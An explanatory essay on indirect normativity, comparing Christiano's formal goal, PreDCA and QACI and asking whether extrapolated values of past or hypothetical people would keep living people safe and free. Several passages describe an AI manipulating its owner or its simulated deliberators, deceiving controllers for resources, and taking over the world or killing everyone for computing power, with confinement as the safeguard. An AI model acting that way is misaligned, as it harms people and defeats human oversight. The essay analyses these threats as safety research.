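# Would the extrapolated values of past or hypothetical people protect the people alive now?

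## Goals defined by what past or hypothetical people would want

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an approach in AI safety in which designers give an AI a goal by describing a procedure that would arrive at good values, instead of writing down the values themselves. In some versions, the AI is to pursue what certain people would want after learning, reflecting and deliberating for far longer than they ever did. These wants are called their extrapolated values. The people may be frozen people, meaning real people as they were at a fixed moment in the past, or counterfactual people, who exist only in a hypothetical, such as a copy of a researcher with unlimited time to think. The verdict is the final output of the extrapolation, which determines what the AI should pursue.

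When an AI's goal is defined by what past or hypothetical people would want, the people alive while it acts have no say in what that goal requires. Whether such an AI would still keep them alive, unharmed and in charge of their own lives is disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing why anyone would leave them out.

### The trouble with present wishes

Suppose designers tell an AI to satisfy whatever people want. People's wants are part of the world, so a capable AI can change them. If Anna wants to live by the sea, the AI can build her a house there, or it can persuade her that she never much liked the sea. Either way, Anna's wishes end up satisfied. The instruction allows both, and persuasion may well be easier.

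A partial remedy is to make the AI treat what people say as evidence. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the pages on value learning in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner, which is a system built to collect reward, might aim to hear the word itself, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it more often. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it should promote, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. One participant in the discussion under the guide doubted that training could reliably produce a value learner, because the same training examples also fit an AI that forces its owner to say the word. The designs below set that worry aside by assuming that someone can build an AI that pursues a goal as written,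 and they propose what that goal should be.

If an AI is designed to learn and pursue whatever its owner wants at the time it acts, then even if it learns correctly, it can still change its target by changing the owner. To prevent this, a designer has to define the target by something the AI's actions cannot affect. What people wanted in the past meets this condition, because causes do not run backwards. What people would want in a hypothetical situation also meets it, provided that the situation is described exactly, because nothing that happens in the world changes what a fully specified computation would output.

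### Three ways to write such a goal

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without any caveats and not obviously bring about terrible consequences. The goal's first ingredient is a mathematical description of a single human brain. The designers can write this description without understanding the brain, by collecting high-resolution data about a real person and defining the description as the simplest system that would match the data. The second ingredient is an environment for this person to think in, with a computer that has no limits on memory or time.

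In the discussion under his announcement of the essay, *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), Christiano described what might happen next. The counterfactual person would probably first make a pleasant place to work. Then they would create colleagues, who could be further copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. This community takes as long as it likes to work out what should be done, and the process then outputs a single number, U. The AI's only goal is to make U high. A single number can steer the AI because the community can simulate the real world, including the AI, and set U according to how well the AI behaved there.

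These people would change. Christiano remarked that one of the first things they would notice is that they are in a hypothetical, and he expected his own views on the moral standing of hypothetical people to shift if he discovered this about himself. A small decision by whoever builds the model could also change the verdict after centuries of simulated reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the design, uses hunger as its example. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the emulation, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what grounds sympathy for others.

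Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a goal based on a person frozen at one point in time, rather than on a community of deliberators. The overview *PreDCA* describes her protocol, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), based on a talk she gave. The AI first looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The programmer who started the AI meets this definition, but so do her parents, so the AI has to narrow the candidates. It keeps those that were causally close to its launch (a person at the keyboard is closer than a person in the next room) and whose competence is in the human range. The limit on competence is meant to exclude superintelligent agents that some far-fetched hypothesis might place behind the AI's creation.

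The AI then infers what the precursor was trying to achieve. For any candidate utility function U, meaning a rule that assigns a value to outcomes, Kosoy defines a score g:

g = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well on U as what the agent actually did)

If only one random policy in a million could match an agent's conduct, its g is about 20. On its own, this measure would favour absurd utility functions, such as one that a table maximizes by being exactly the table it is. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses U, which makes the probability of each utility function proportional to 2^(g − K). For example, using made-up numbers, if "she wants her family to be well" has g = 60 and K = 40, its weight is 2^20. If "she wants to make precisely the movements she made" has g = 200 and K = 260, its weight is 2^−60, so the AI all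 but discards it even though it fits her behaviour better. If several candidates for the user remain, the AI combines their utility functions, perhaps weighted by how plausible each candidate is.

The user is a frozen person because she is defined as an agent at one instant before the AI existed. The AI may extrapolate from that instant how she would have gone on to act, but what the actual woman does after the launch doesn't affect which utility function the AI should maximize.

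Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed a plan called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which combines long deliberation with reliance on a person as they were at a fixed time in the past. Before the AI's main code runs, a program writes a large file of random text to a user's computer. The user spends a set interval with the file and sends back an answer. The first sketch of the plan used an interval of one day, with longer intervals as an option. The random text serves only to mark a place in the past where other text could have been, and the AI's goal depends on how the user would have answered that other text.

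The first hypothetical text might be a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. Nobody can settle that in a day, so the user writes down whatever progress they made, and the user in another hypothetical run of the same day starts by reading those notes. That user continues the work and writes notes for the next run. This repeats until the user in one of the runs declares the work finished and returns a piece of formal mathematics. Repeating the day with different notes therefore gives one person unlimited time to think.

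Most of the work in QACI is defining "the file on that computer" in pure mathematics. Tamsin Leake and Persson do this with pairs of short, fast programs. One program extracts the file from a complete description of the world and leaves a remainder, and the other rebuilds the world from that remainder and any other file of the same length. The formula can then put a new question in the file's place, run the laws of physics forward, and search the resulting world for the answer. A cryptographic signature calculated from both the question and the answer links them. Since no one knows the exact laws and starting state of our universe, the formula includes all the possible ones and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The result is a function that scores every possible action between 0 and 1. The AI returns the action with the highest expected score and halts. Leake expects that this action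 would build and launch a better AI.

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly reported building an AI based on any of these designs. Christiano did not think his goal was adequate when he published it, and he wrote in the announcement that nobody would want to run an AI with it. He later described approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length, and in a later definition he made the goal depend on living people under protection. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, now pursues a different kind of plan that begins with monitoring a model's training to detect structure as it appears. Kosoy's talk presented PreDCA as a collection of parts, some more developed than others. QACI, which PreDCA helped inspire, has the most explicit formulas of the three, but Leake and Persson marked the rule for combining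 rival scoring functions as a guess and left the signature's hash function to be specified later.

### How much of the incentive to manipulate goes away

In all three designs, the AI gains nothing by changing what living people want, because its goal does not depend on their wishes. Leake explains that the program defining the score is deterministic and ignores all input, so its true result is fixed before the AI acts. Tampering with records would not help either. If the AI destroyed every trace of its frozen user, it would not change the user's values and would only know less about its own goal.

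A commenter on Christiano's announcement raised one way the AI might influence the hypothetical people. The AI cannot send anything into the hypothetical, but the people there may think about the AI or simulate it. Their conclusions would then depend on how it behaves, so an AI that understood this could behave in whatever way would lead them to output a goal that is easy to maximize. The commenter thought this was a strong argument against any kind of indirect normativity. Another participant replied that the AI has no power over a program that ignores it, and that the people inside should treat the outer AI like any other dangerous AI and not run it.

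That reply works for a design in which they never need to examine the AI. In Christiano's design they do, because the number they output is supposed to reflect what the AI did. The defence then depends on their waiting to examine the AI until they know how to do so safely. With unlimited time this is not much to ask, but nothing in the formula enforces it.

The other limit is that a fixed target removes only the motive to manipulate people in order to change the goal. An AI that needs land, electricity or freedom from interference can still have reasons to deceive the people who control them. Whether it acts on those reasons depends on what it concludes the past or hypothetical people would want.

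### A goal that nobody can compute

The AI cannot look up the verdict because each of these definitions, though exact, would take far too much computation to evaluate. A goal of this sort is an unresolved goal, and the AI's uncertainty about its content is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation that someone has fully specified but no one has run.

The definition of π completely determines its billionth digit, an example the overview of PreDCA also uses. But a reader who has neither calculated the digit nor looked it up is still uncertain about it, and can only give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one in ten. That reader should turn down a bet on 7 that pays less than nine to one. Leake likewise says that the QACI formula contains no logical uncertainty, while the AI that has to guess at it has a great deal.

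Some unresolved quantities are much easier to guess than others. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is simple to define but infeasible to count exactly. Number theory still gives an excellent estimate, because roughly one in 9 × 10^29 numbers of about that size is prime. There is no known shortcut for finding a far-off digit of π, so a guess made without the full calculation has a one in ten chance of being right. It matters a great deal whether the verdict of a long human deliberation can be estimated in advance, like the count of primes, or is as hard to guess as the digit.

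Leake argues that it resembles the count. She imagines asking whether a particular young man is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle at this moment. If this is taken literally as a question about a universe computed forward from its first state, answering it requires computing the universe's whole history. But anyone who knows a little about young men can answer it without doing so. An AI that is smarter than people should guess at least as well as they do, and it can ask people if it doesn't understand them well enough.

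Until it knows better, such an AI has to act on estimates. *Superintelligence 21* describes the usual rule for a value learner, which in symbols says to choose the action a that maximizes

Σ P(w | a) · P(V | w) · V(w), summed over worlds w and value functions V.

Here P(w | a) is the probability that the action leads to world w, P(V | w) is the probability that V is the correct set of values if w is the real world, and V(w) is how good w is by those values. When the goal is unresolved, P(V | w) stays spread over different possible sets of values even if the AI knows every physical fact, because the AI still lacks the mathematical knowledge to determine which set is correct.

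The interim period is the time when the AI is already acting but can only estimate the verdict. One commenter on Christiano's announcement sketched a variant in which this period ends after a set number of steps, when the AI hands control to a simulated research team. Christiano's own version gives the counterfactual people a computer that no physical machine could match, and QACI's formula ranges over every possible universe, so in these two proposals the interim period may never end. The AI's estimates can improve, but it will probably never see the verdict itself.

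### Where that leaves living people

If nearly everyone alive thirty years after launch objected to something the AI was building, none of the three formulas would take that objection as an input. Christiano's design would still use brain data that were by then thirty years old, along with an environment defined mathematically. In PreDCA the user is a woman at an instant before the launch, and in QACI the user is a person on one particular day.

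Living people's objections can still matter in two indirect ways. The extrapolated people may believe that the wishes of living people ought to count, in which case the verdict will reflect those wishes. The AI may also treat the objections as evidence of how the frozen or counterfactual people would feel, since living people resemble them. But if the AI became confident that the extrapolated people would favour the project, the objections would carry no weight by themselves. A participant in the 2012 discussion raised a related worry, that U would become obsolete as humanity changed. The reply was that the hypothetical computer can simulate the sorts of minds that people later turn themselves into. Those simulations would inform the deliberators about future people but would not oblige the deliberators to care about them.

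Another commenter described Christiano's arrangement as a possible trade between an AI and the people inside a computation. The AI has power over our world, but its goal concerns only the computation. The people inside the computation care a great deal about our world but have no direct influence on it. The AI would make our world good, and in return they would output a high number. People alive now would not be a party to this trade, even though it is about them.

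The people alive now need an AI with such a goal to protect them, which means keeping them both safe (alive and unharmed) and free (able to run their own lives). People in comfortable custody are safe but not free, and people whom a powerful AI leaves entirely to themselves may be free but not safe.

Under these designs, the protection of living people depends on two separate hopes. The first is that the extrapolated people, after all their reflection, would want living people kept safe and free. That depends on human values and what long reflection does to them, and it would be true or false even if no one ever built the AI. The second is that the AI would act protectively from the start, when it can only estimate what the extrapolated people would want. That depends on how the AI reasons and what evidence it can get.

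If the extrapolated people would be kind to living people but the AI cannot tell at first, it may do irreparable harm before it finds out. If they would be indifferent but the AI initially assumes they would be kind, it could treat living people well for years and then stop as its estimates improve.

Christiano's argument for the hope about the interim period assumes that the AI can carry out any reasoning that humans can. People already suspect that U would be low in a world where the AI tortures humans. The AI can therefore suspect this too, and will avoid torture and anything else that people have reason to think would lower U. If it cannot follow the reasoning by itself, it can use humans' models of one another or ask people.

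A commenter replied with a thought experiment in which the brain data in the definition are replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and the definition begins with a brute-force search for the data that match it. The goal is the same, and humans who know where the hash came from can still say that torture is probably bad under that goal. An AI that has only the formula cannot work this out. Supposing that the AI can reason as we do is therefore a substantial assumption, which depends on what the AI knows about the world as well as on its intelligence. The commenter also doubted that asking people would help, because an AI with no model of a human might not know what to ask, and people could not answer in its terms without a formal definition of "torture".

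The term "eventually-Friendly" comes from the same discussion. It describes an AI that has the right goal, but in a form so complicated that for a long time the AI can only gather resources and compute. In doing so, it might destroy the world it was supposed to serve. One participant was less alarmed, and thought that an AI able to work out that it should take over the world for the sake of U could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

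Leake does not count on that. The AI in her plan has no instruction to care about the world around it, and she writes that it would take over that world and kill everyone in it for their computing power if it could. Her plan therefore confines the AI to a sealed system that lets nothing out except the single action it returns. Protection then depends on the seal holding and on how well the AI has estimated that action's score.

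## The case that these people would want the living kept safe and free

If the AI could estimate the verdict perfectly, the lives and freedom of living people would depend only on what the extrapolated people want for them. Those who expect a good answer may need to assume only that the extrapolated people would have mild concern for the living and no strong wish to be rid of them, because protecting the living would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so an AI able to collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to its inhabitants.

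A participant in the discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argued that selfish wishes are easier to reconcile than wishes about how other people live. Selfish wishes mostly concern a person's own life, and the universe has enough resources for people who want different things to live differently. But a bigger universe doesn't make it any easier to satisfy someone who believes that nobody anywhere should eat meat. Abundance makes it easy to keep people alive, but it does less for their freedom.

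### Four arguments for protection

The simplest reason to expect concern for living people is self-interest. A researcher might let designers define an AI's goal by her values as they stand on a Monday. On Tuesday, the person whose values the AI uses is still alive and only a day older. On Monday she wanted to live through the week and make her own decisions, so an AI that killed her or locked her up on Tuesday would be acting against the values that define its goal. This assumes that, after long reflection, she would still want to live and would still regard the woman of Tuesday as herself. The argument also covers only the people whose values went into the goal. If the goal rests on a single user, as it normally does in QACI and PreDCA, self-interest gives the AI no reason to protect anyone else.

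She also wants her parents and friends to be well, they have friends of their own, and she would be horrified to learn that strangers had died on her account. For this to protect everyone, she has to care at least a little about people she will never meet, and still care after a very long deliberation. She also has to want people to be free as well as safe, which affection doesn't guarantee, since loving parents often restrict their children.

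Extrapolated people with very different aims may still agree on the value of survival and liberty, because almost anything a person wants to do, from raising a family to finishing a symphony, requires being alive and free to do it. But this is mainly a reason to want survival and liberty for oneself. Someone who wants a cathedral finished needs living masons today, but would not need them once an AI could build it alone. Some aims would still require other people, since a language needs speakers. For the most part, though, the argument covers others only if the extrapolated people want them to succeed in their own aims, in which case it depends on the same concern for strangers as the argument from affection.

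Leake's argument depends less on what anyone in particular wants. In her dialogue explaining QACI, one character objects that people want an AI to follow their values as they change, whereas a goal taken from the past would lock in the old ones. Another replies that people do want to lock in some of their values, namely those that govern how the others may change. Hardly anyone, for example, would want to be able to become a person who wishes for everyone to suffer as much as possible. A third adds that a reasonable user would ask for something like a world in which everyone can reflect on their own values and choose which to endorse, and in which philosophy continues so that people can find ways to resolve their conflicts. Such a user would not ask for everyone to be forced to watch the most popular television show of 2023.

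If the verdict took this form, the wishes of living people would matter after all. A woman born long after the launch would have a say in her own life because a user who died before her birth wanted everyone to have one. Such a verdict would also require keeping people both safe and free, since the dead cannot reflect and prisoners have few choices.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends that AI researchers show the same restraint, by first ending the period of acute danger and then letting civilization mature before anyone makes lasting decisions about the future. Part of the appeal is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. People who are unsure what is good lose little by letting others keep looking for the answer, and they avoid making a mistake permanent.

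But option value is greatest for people who are still unsure. A user who has thought for a day has good reason to leave things open. A community that has deliberated for a million years may believe it has found the answer, and it would then need some other reason to let living people choose differently. It might value their choosing for its own sake, or think that a good life must be chosen by the person living it. Leake's argument assumes that some such conviction is there from the start and lasts, which is much of what "reasonable" means in her description of the user.

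### Who the extrapolated people are, and when they lived

All four arguments are strongest for a user frozen last week. She is still alive, and so is nearly everyone she cared about. Everyone now living already existed when the designers fixed the goal, except for about two and a half million babies born since. She knows what people's lives are like and what they would object to. Her self-interest would still protect only her, but a goal based on everyone alive last week would extend that protection to almost all of humanity.

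As time passes, fewer of the living have an earlier self among the people whose values set the goal. The median age of the world's population is about 31, so if the goal came from everyone alive 31 years ago, about half of the people now living would have no earlier self among them. After about 120 years, nobody living would have one, unless people came to live much longer than they do now. The argument that people want survival and liberty for the sake of their own plans disappears along with these earlier selves.

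Affection makes up for some of the loss. A woman frozen at twenty-five may want good things for any future children without knowing who they will be. But the frozen people may also dislike what later generations have become. In 1950, British courts could send men to prison for having sex with men. If an AI had taken its goal from the British population of that year, it would leave gay men free today only if extrapolation had changed the attitudes behind that law. Extrapolation is meant to correct mistakes of this kind, but it is uncertain whether it would do so reliably. Of the four arguments, only Leake's gives the frozen people a direct reason to protect ways of life that they would never choose.

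Even people who have an earlier self in the frozen population may not get the protection they now want. A devout woman of twenty probably wants to be alive at fifty. She may also want someone to stop her from losing her faith. If she has lost it by fifty and is glad, an AI that followed her younger self's values might keep her alive and well while working to bring her back to the church.

A purely hypothetical person has the least personal stake in the living. The counterfactual person in Christiano's design has a real researcher's memories, including those of a real family, but will never rejoin that family. Nothing the AI does to living people will happen to this person. Unless they regard the original researcher as themselves, they have no selfish reason to protect anyone outside the hypothetical, and they don't need living people's help with anything they do inside it. Their remaining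 reasons are affection for the people they remember and principled concern for a world they cannot enter.

QACI has a version of this problem even though its user is a real person from the recent past. If she opens her file and finds a meaningful question instead of random text, she can tell she is in one of the hypothetical runs. Leake's dialogue asks whether the discovery might drive her mad, and one character answers by pointing out that they themselves are fictional. The argument is that some worlds are more real than others, in the sense that more of what matters happens in them. Very little of what matters happens in a fictional person's own surroundings, so it makes sense for them to try to influence the world that contains the fiction, generally by cooperating with whatever that world seems to be using them for.

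This argument gives a hypothetical person a reason to pay attention to the outer world. It doesn't settle what they should want to happen there, because a cruel person could accept every step and use the influence cruelly. The character also claims only that some people understand the matter well enough to act correctly when they find out. The designers would have to pick someone who has that understanding and also cares about strangers.

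### Would everyone's values converge?

The designers' choice of people would matter much less if everyone would come to want the same things after good enough reflection. Someone defended a claim close to this convergence in the discussion under *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024), an essay which argues that designers need only point an AI towards human values and can let it work out what those values are. A participant asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud in 2022, lacked the right values, or had them and made mistakes that more intelligence or more time would have prevented.

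The reply gave a 60% probability to the view that both of them, and almost everyone else, would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. On this view, most human evil comes from error, above all overconfidence. The defender suggested that this error has an evolutionary origin. Our ancestors competed at lying and detecting lies, and the liars mostly won by coming to believe their own lies, which left people with a flattering view of themselves. Reflection that removed this self-deception would also remove much of the harm people do.

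The participant who had asked was not persuaded, and doubted that people have one settled set of values for reflection to uncover. A person may value different things in an ordinary society than they would if they controlled the universe, and perhaps should not trust that other self, much as the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted the ruler he became. This participant was uncomfortable with the idea of an AI maximizing even their own extrapolated values. They also described a believer who thinks it vital to keep their faith and would ask a superintelligent assistant to help them do so. People begin to reflect with opinions about which reflections are safe, so two people could faithfully follow their own standards and never agree.

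The defender also argued that if values do not converge, everything depends on whose values the AI extrapolates, but that in practice the candidates are AI alignment researchers, who tend to have altruistic concern for all of humanity. The objector answered that people could have said the same about Bankman-Fried before his disaster. The defender replied that they would be fairly comfortable with an AI that maximized Bankman-Fried's extrapolated values. The objector preferred to design a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and to point the AI at that process instead of at any one person's reflection.

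Neither side had evidence about what long reflection would do to Mao, and his life fits either account. The religious example is harder for the defender to answer. To be "rational enough", a person has to be willing to question their deepest commitments, but someone who isn't willing may never agree to become so. Forcing them to change would make the resulting values less obviously their own. Philosophers have long had a similar worry about defining a person's good by the advice of an idealized self. Convergence would make it matter less whose values were chosen, but it would protect the living only if the shared values were kind to them.

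### What people say about strangers' survival

Surveys can at least show where reflection would start. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In a British sample of 257, 83% ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst. The researchers then asked that 83% whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Only 23% of them chose the second.

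So most of them did not regard extinction as far worse than a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. Schubert and colleagues attribute this partly to people's strong feeling for those who die, since most of the deaths have already occurred at 80%. To test this, they asked another group the same question about zebras, expecting less sympathy for the individual victims. The share choosing the second difference rose to 44%. This supports the argument from affection, because it suggests that people considering a disaster on this scale think first of the people in it.

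People might not keep that priority after reflection. Another British group read a short reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance that survivors could recover and have a long future, and 50% judged the second difference to be greater. Among people who learned that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and much happier future, the figure was 77%. In an American sample, it rose from 19% to 39% with the reminder and to 67% with the happy future. In both countries, people who did better on a test of whether they question their first answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues caution against treating the unprompted answers as people's well-considered views.

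These results are consistent with reflective people still caring about those alive now. The figures include only participants who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome. But the prompts led participants to give less weight to the victims and more to the long future, and Schubert and colleagues observe that if extinction is uniquely bad, humanity should be prepared to make substantial sacrifices to realize its potential. The living would have to make those sacrifices. Values that shifted further in this direction could strongly protect humanity but give less protection to the particular people alive now.

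The researchers also recruited people whose most important cause was reducing the risk of such disasters. With no prompt, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking judged extinction to be uniquely bad. The group is small, but a frozen user drawn from AI safety research would probably have more in common with them than with the general public.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and a Chinese one. Between 66% and 70% of people said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society to prioritize, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, which all concern the lives of people alive now.

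These priorities were hard to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them to consider how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. This lowered the median likelihood they then required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and other issues. In another experiment, with 568 people, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Their priorities were the same as those of the untrained group.

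So a paragraph of text changed a judgement about which loss is greater, but 15 minutes of instruction did not change practical priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that those priorities may be relatively fixed, although the participants may also have failed to apply the lesson, or may have been reasoning that way already. If concern for the needs of the living is that stable, that supports the case for protection. But the failure of 15 minutes of training to change priorities is weak evidence about what centuries of thought would do. In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose the consideration to present, and participants could not argue back. Deliberative polls go further, because a sample of citizens reads balanced briefings and argues in moderated groups, usually over a few days, before answering the same questions again. Even these participants don't become much wiser or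 live much longer, whereas the extrapolated people would.

The respondents were also all alive, so a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them and their families. Their answers therefore combine concern for strangers with the wish to survive. A hypothetical person's survival is not at stake in our world, but hypothetical people can't be surveyed.

### What people say about strangers' freedom

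Surveys about extinction reveal little about whether people want others to run their own lives. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues tested this directly in *Free to Fail?* (2023), which reports two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant made a decision that affected a real stranger's bonus. The stranger could take $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing, and was about to take the gamble because they were mistaken about the odds. Participants knew the stranger would prefer the $4 if properly informed.

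About 85% of the participants who could correct the mistake and leave the stranger to choose did so. Others could intervene only by removing the choice and giving the stranger the $4, and about a third of them did. It made little difference whether the mistake was the stranger's own fault. This is encouraging for the freedom of living people, since most participants refused to overrule a stranger even when they knew what the stranger would want with better information.

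Their reasons were mixed, though. In the second experiment, some participants had to assign one of the two options themselves, and about 70% assigned the $4. This is more than the third who would take the choice away, and the difference reflects people who thought the $4 was better for the stranger but would not impose it. Bartling and colleagues estimate that they make up 34% of the population. A larger group, 53%, cared only about how well off the stranger would be. Some of them left the stranger alone because they disagreed that the $4 was better than the gamble, which is worth $5 on average.

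People who care only about welfare would restrict someone's freedom whenever they were confident that this would make the person better off. In ordinary life they are often too unsure to interfere. After long enough deliberation, they might know far more about what makes lives go well and have much less doubt. Reflection could then make them more willing to overrule the living for the living's own good, unless it also led them to value free choice for its own sake. The experiments didn't test whether reflection has that effect, and they involved a $4 bonus, which matters much less than how someone should live.

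Respect for strangers' choices also varies from place to place. *Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, reports a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in nationally representative samples from 58 countries. Overall, people preferred policies that leave others free to choose over policies that restrict them, but the strength of this preference varied a lot, both between and within countries. Unless long reflection would erase these differences, the freedom of the living could depend on which country the frozen user came from.

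## The case that idealized people might not protect actual ones

Surveys can only reach people as they are now, but the designs depend on people changed by long reflection. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about how such a person would regard the ordinary human they used to be. Most of them were interested in what makes something good for someone, not in AI, but some of their objections apply to any goal based on extrapolated values.

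### Advice from a better-informed self

What is good for a person can differ both from what she wants and from what she would want if she knew all the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives an example of each. A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains water but that actually contains bleach. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and so would have no wish to look it up.

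Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, dealt with this by making the informed person an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls the result A+. What matters is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007), not what A+ wants for himself. The filmgoer's adviser would want her to look up the time.

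Rosati (1995) named accounts of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must connect with what moves that person, and that motives formed with full information are better than motives formed in ignorance. These intuitions are easy to combine when the idealization is small, because an adviser who knows a few more facts than Anna is still clearly Anna. An adviser who has experienced every life open to her and is far more intelligent may be a better judge, but there is less reason to expect this adviser to care about the same things she does.

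Railton's theory describes what is good for a person but doesn't enforce it. If A+, the idealized version of A, would want A to give up painting, then painting isn't good for A, but nobody makes him stop. An AI that acted on what A+ wants might make him stop. Railton also gives each person their own adviser, whereas a design with one frozen user has that user's extrapolated self judge everyone's lives. Even if an idealized Anna would be kind to the actual Anna, she might not be kind to Ben, whose memories and attachments she doesn't share.

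### Better off dead

The philosopher David Sobel published four objections to full-information accounts of well-being in 1994. One is that the idealized self might decide that the actual self would be better off dead. You might think you would rather not go on living after an accident that caused severe brain damage, even if you would be fairly content afterward. Someone who had experienced much greater understanding and happiness than any human might see an ordinary human life the same way.

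Sobel's concern, as Muehlhauser and Williamson explain it, is that the adviser might recommend death out of bias, judging the life by how far it fell short of the adviser's own rather than by how good it was for the person living it. Recommending death would not be objectionable in itself, since death is sometimes better for a person than the alternative. Muehlhauser and Williamson apply the objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. To work this out, the AI may first have to extrapolate each individual, and an individual's extrapolated self might endorse killing the original.

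Sobel also doubted that an adviser could understand all the lives they had to compare. Perhaps some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one inevitably prejudices the adviser about the next. The adviser could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and recovering so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad.

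Rosati raised a related doubt, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. An adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. She also argued that a person might not care what such an adviser wanted for them. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to.

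Sobel's remaining objection is that a person has too many possible idealized versions. Anna after ten years of reflection may disagree with Anna after a thousand, and it is unclear which should speak for her. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. This would produce a single answer without requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. They admit that it is less clear how this would help with the objection that idealized versions may think the actual person is better off dead. If every delegate has come to look down on ordinary life, a vote won't correct the bias. They also warn that if most of the possible paths lead to insanity, choosing delegates at random could give insane versions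 control.

One participant in the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* traced the bias to people's known tendency to evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and an adviser who compares ordinary life with their own sees an enormous loss. But such judgements can be inconsistent, so a process that turns human wishes into a coherent goal has to replace those judgements with ones about the outcomes themselves. The adviser would then see Anna's life as it is for Anna, and any improvement as a gain for her.

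This answers the objection if loss aversion is the only problem. People do often misjudge lives unlike their own. For example, people who have never had a serious disability tend to rate life with one lower than disabled people do, and better information should narrow that gap. But an adviser with perfectly consistent values could still set a high standard for a life worth living, and most human lives might not meet it.

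Another participant thought that an adviser who found ordinary human life so poor would recommend improving it rather than ending it. Whatever process idealized Anna in the computation could be repeated on the real Anna. That would keep her alive, but she might not want to become someone so different, and the adviser might give her refusal little weight.

*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper, calls it obvious anthropomorphism to think that the ideal judge would despise us. A judge designed from scratch might well have no capacity for contempt. But Christiano's design begins with data from a human brain, and QACI begins with a person at a computer, so human failings are present from the start.

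The most direct defence of the adviser is that advisers are supposed to act for the sake of the person they advise, but Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that full information doesn't guarantee this. John's wish that his neighbour would clean their shared path more often reflects his own goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. The idealized self and the actual self also have different goals, so the theory works only if the adviser has some good will towards the person they used to be. Adding that the adviser is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was meant to define.

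Designers of an AI can accept that circularity because they need only a good result, not a definition of well-being, so they can choose a person who is already benevolent. That benevolence would still have to survive the extrapolation and cover people other than the adviser's former self. The arguments from affection and Leake's argument about reasonable users concern whether it would.

### How far to let reflection go

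Designers could also idealize people less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but not to one who knows only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing. After a year off with a good library, Anna would still be recognizably herself, and she would be unlikely to see her earlier life as comparable to living with brain damage.

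Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a reason for idealizing that suggests where to stop. He compares it to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have them clean their palate between samples, or change the order of the flavours, so that they know what each one is like. Similarly, the adviser is given information and experience to help them understand what an option would really be like. Applied to the designs, this reason would favour changes that help the extrapolated people understand the lives of the living, but not changes that merely make those lives seem small.

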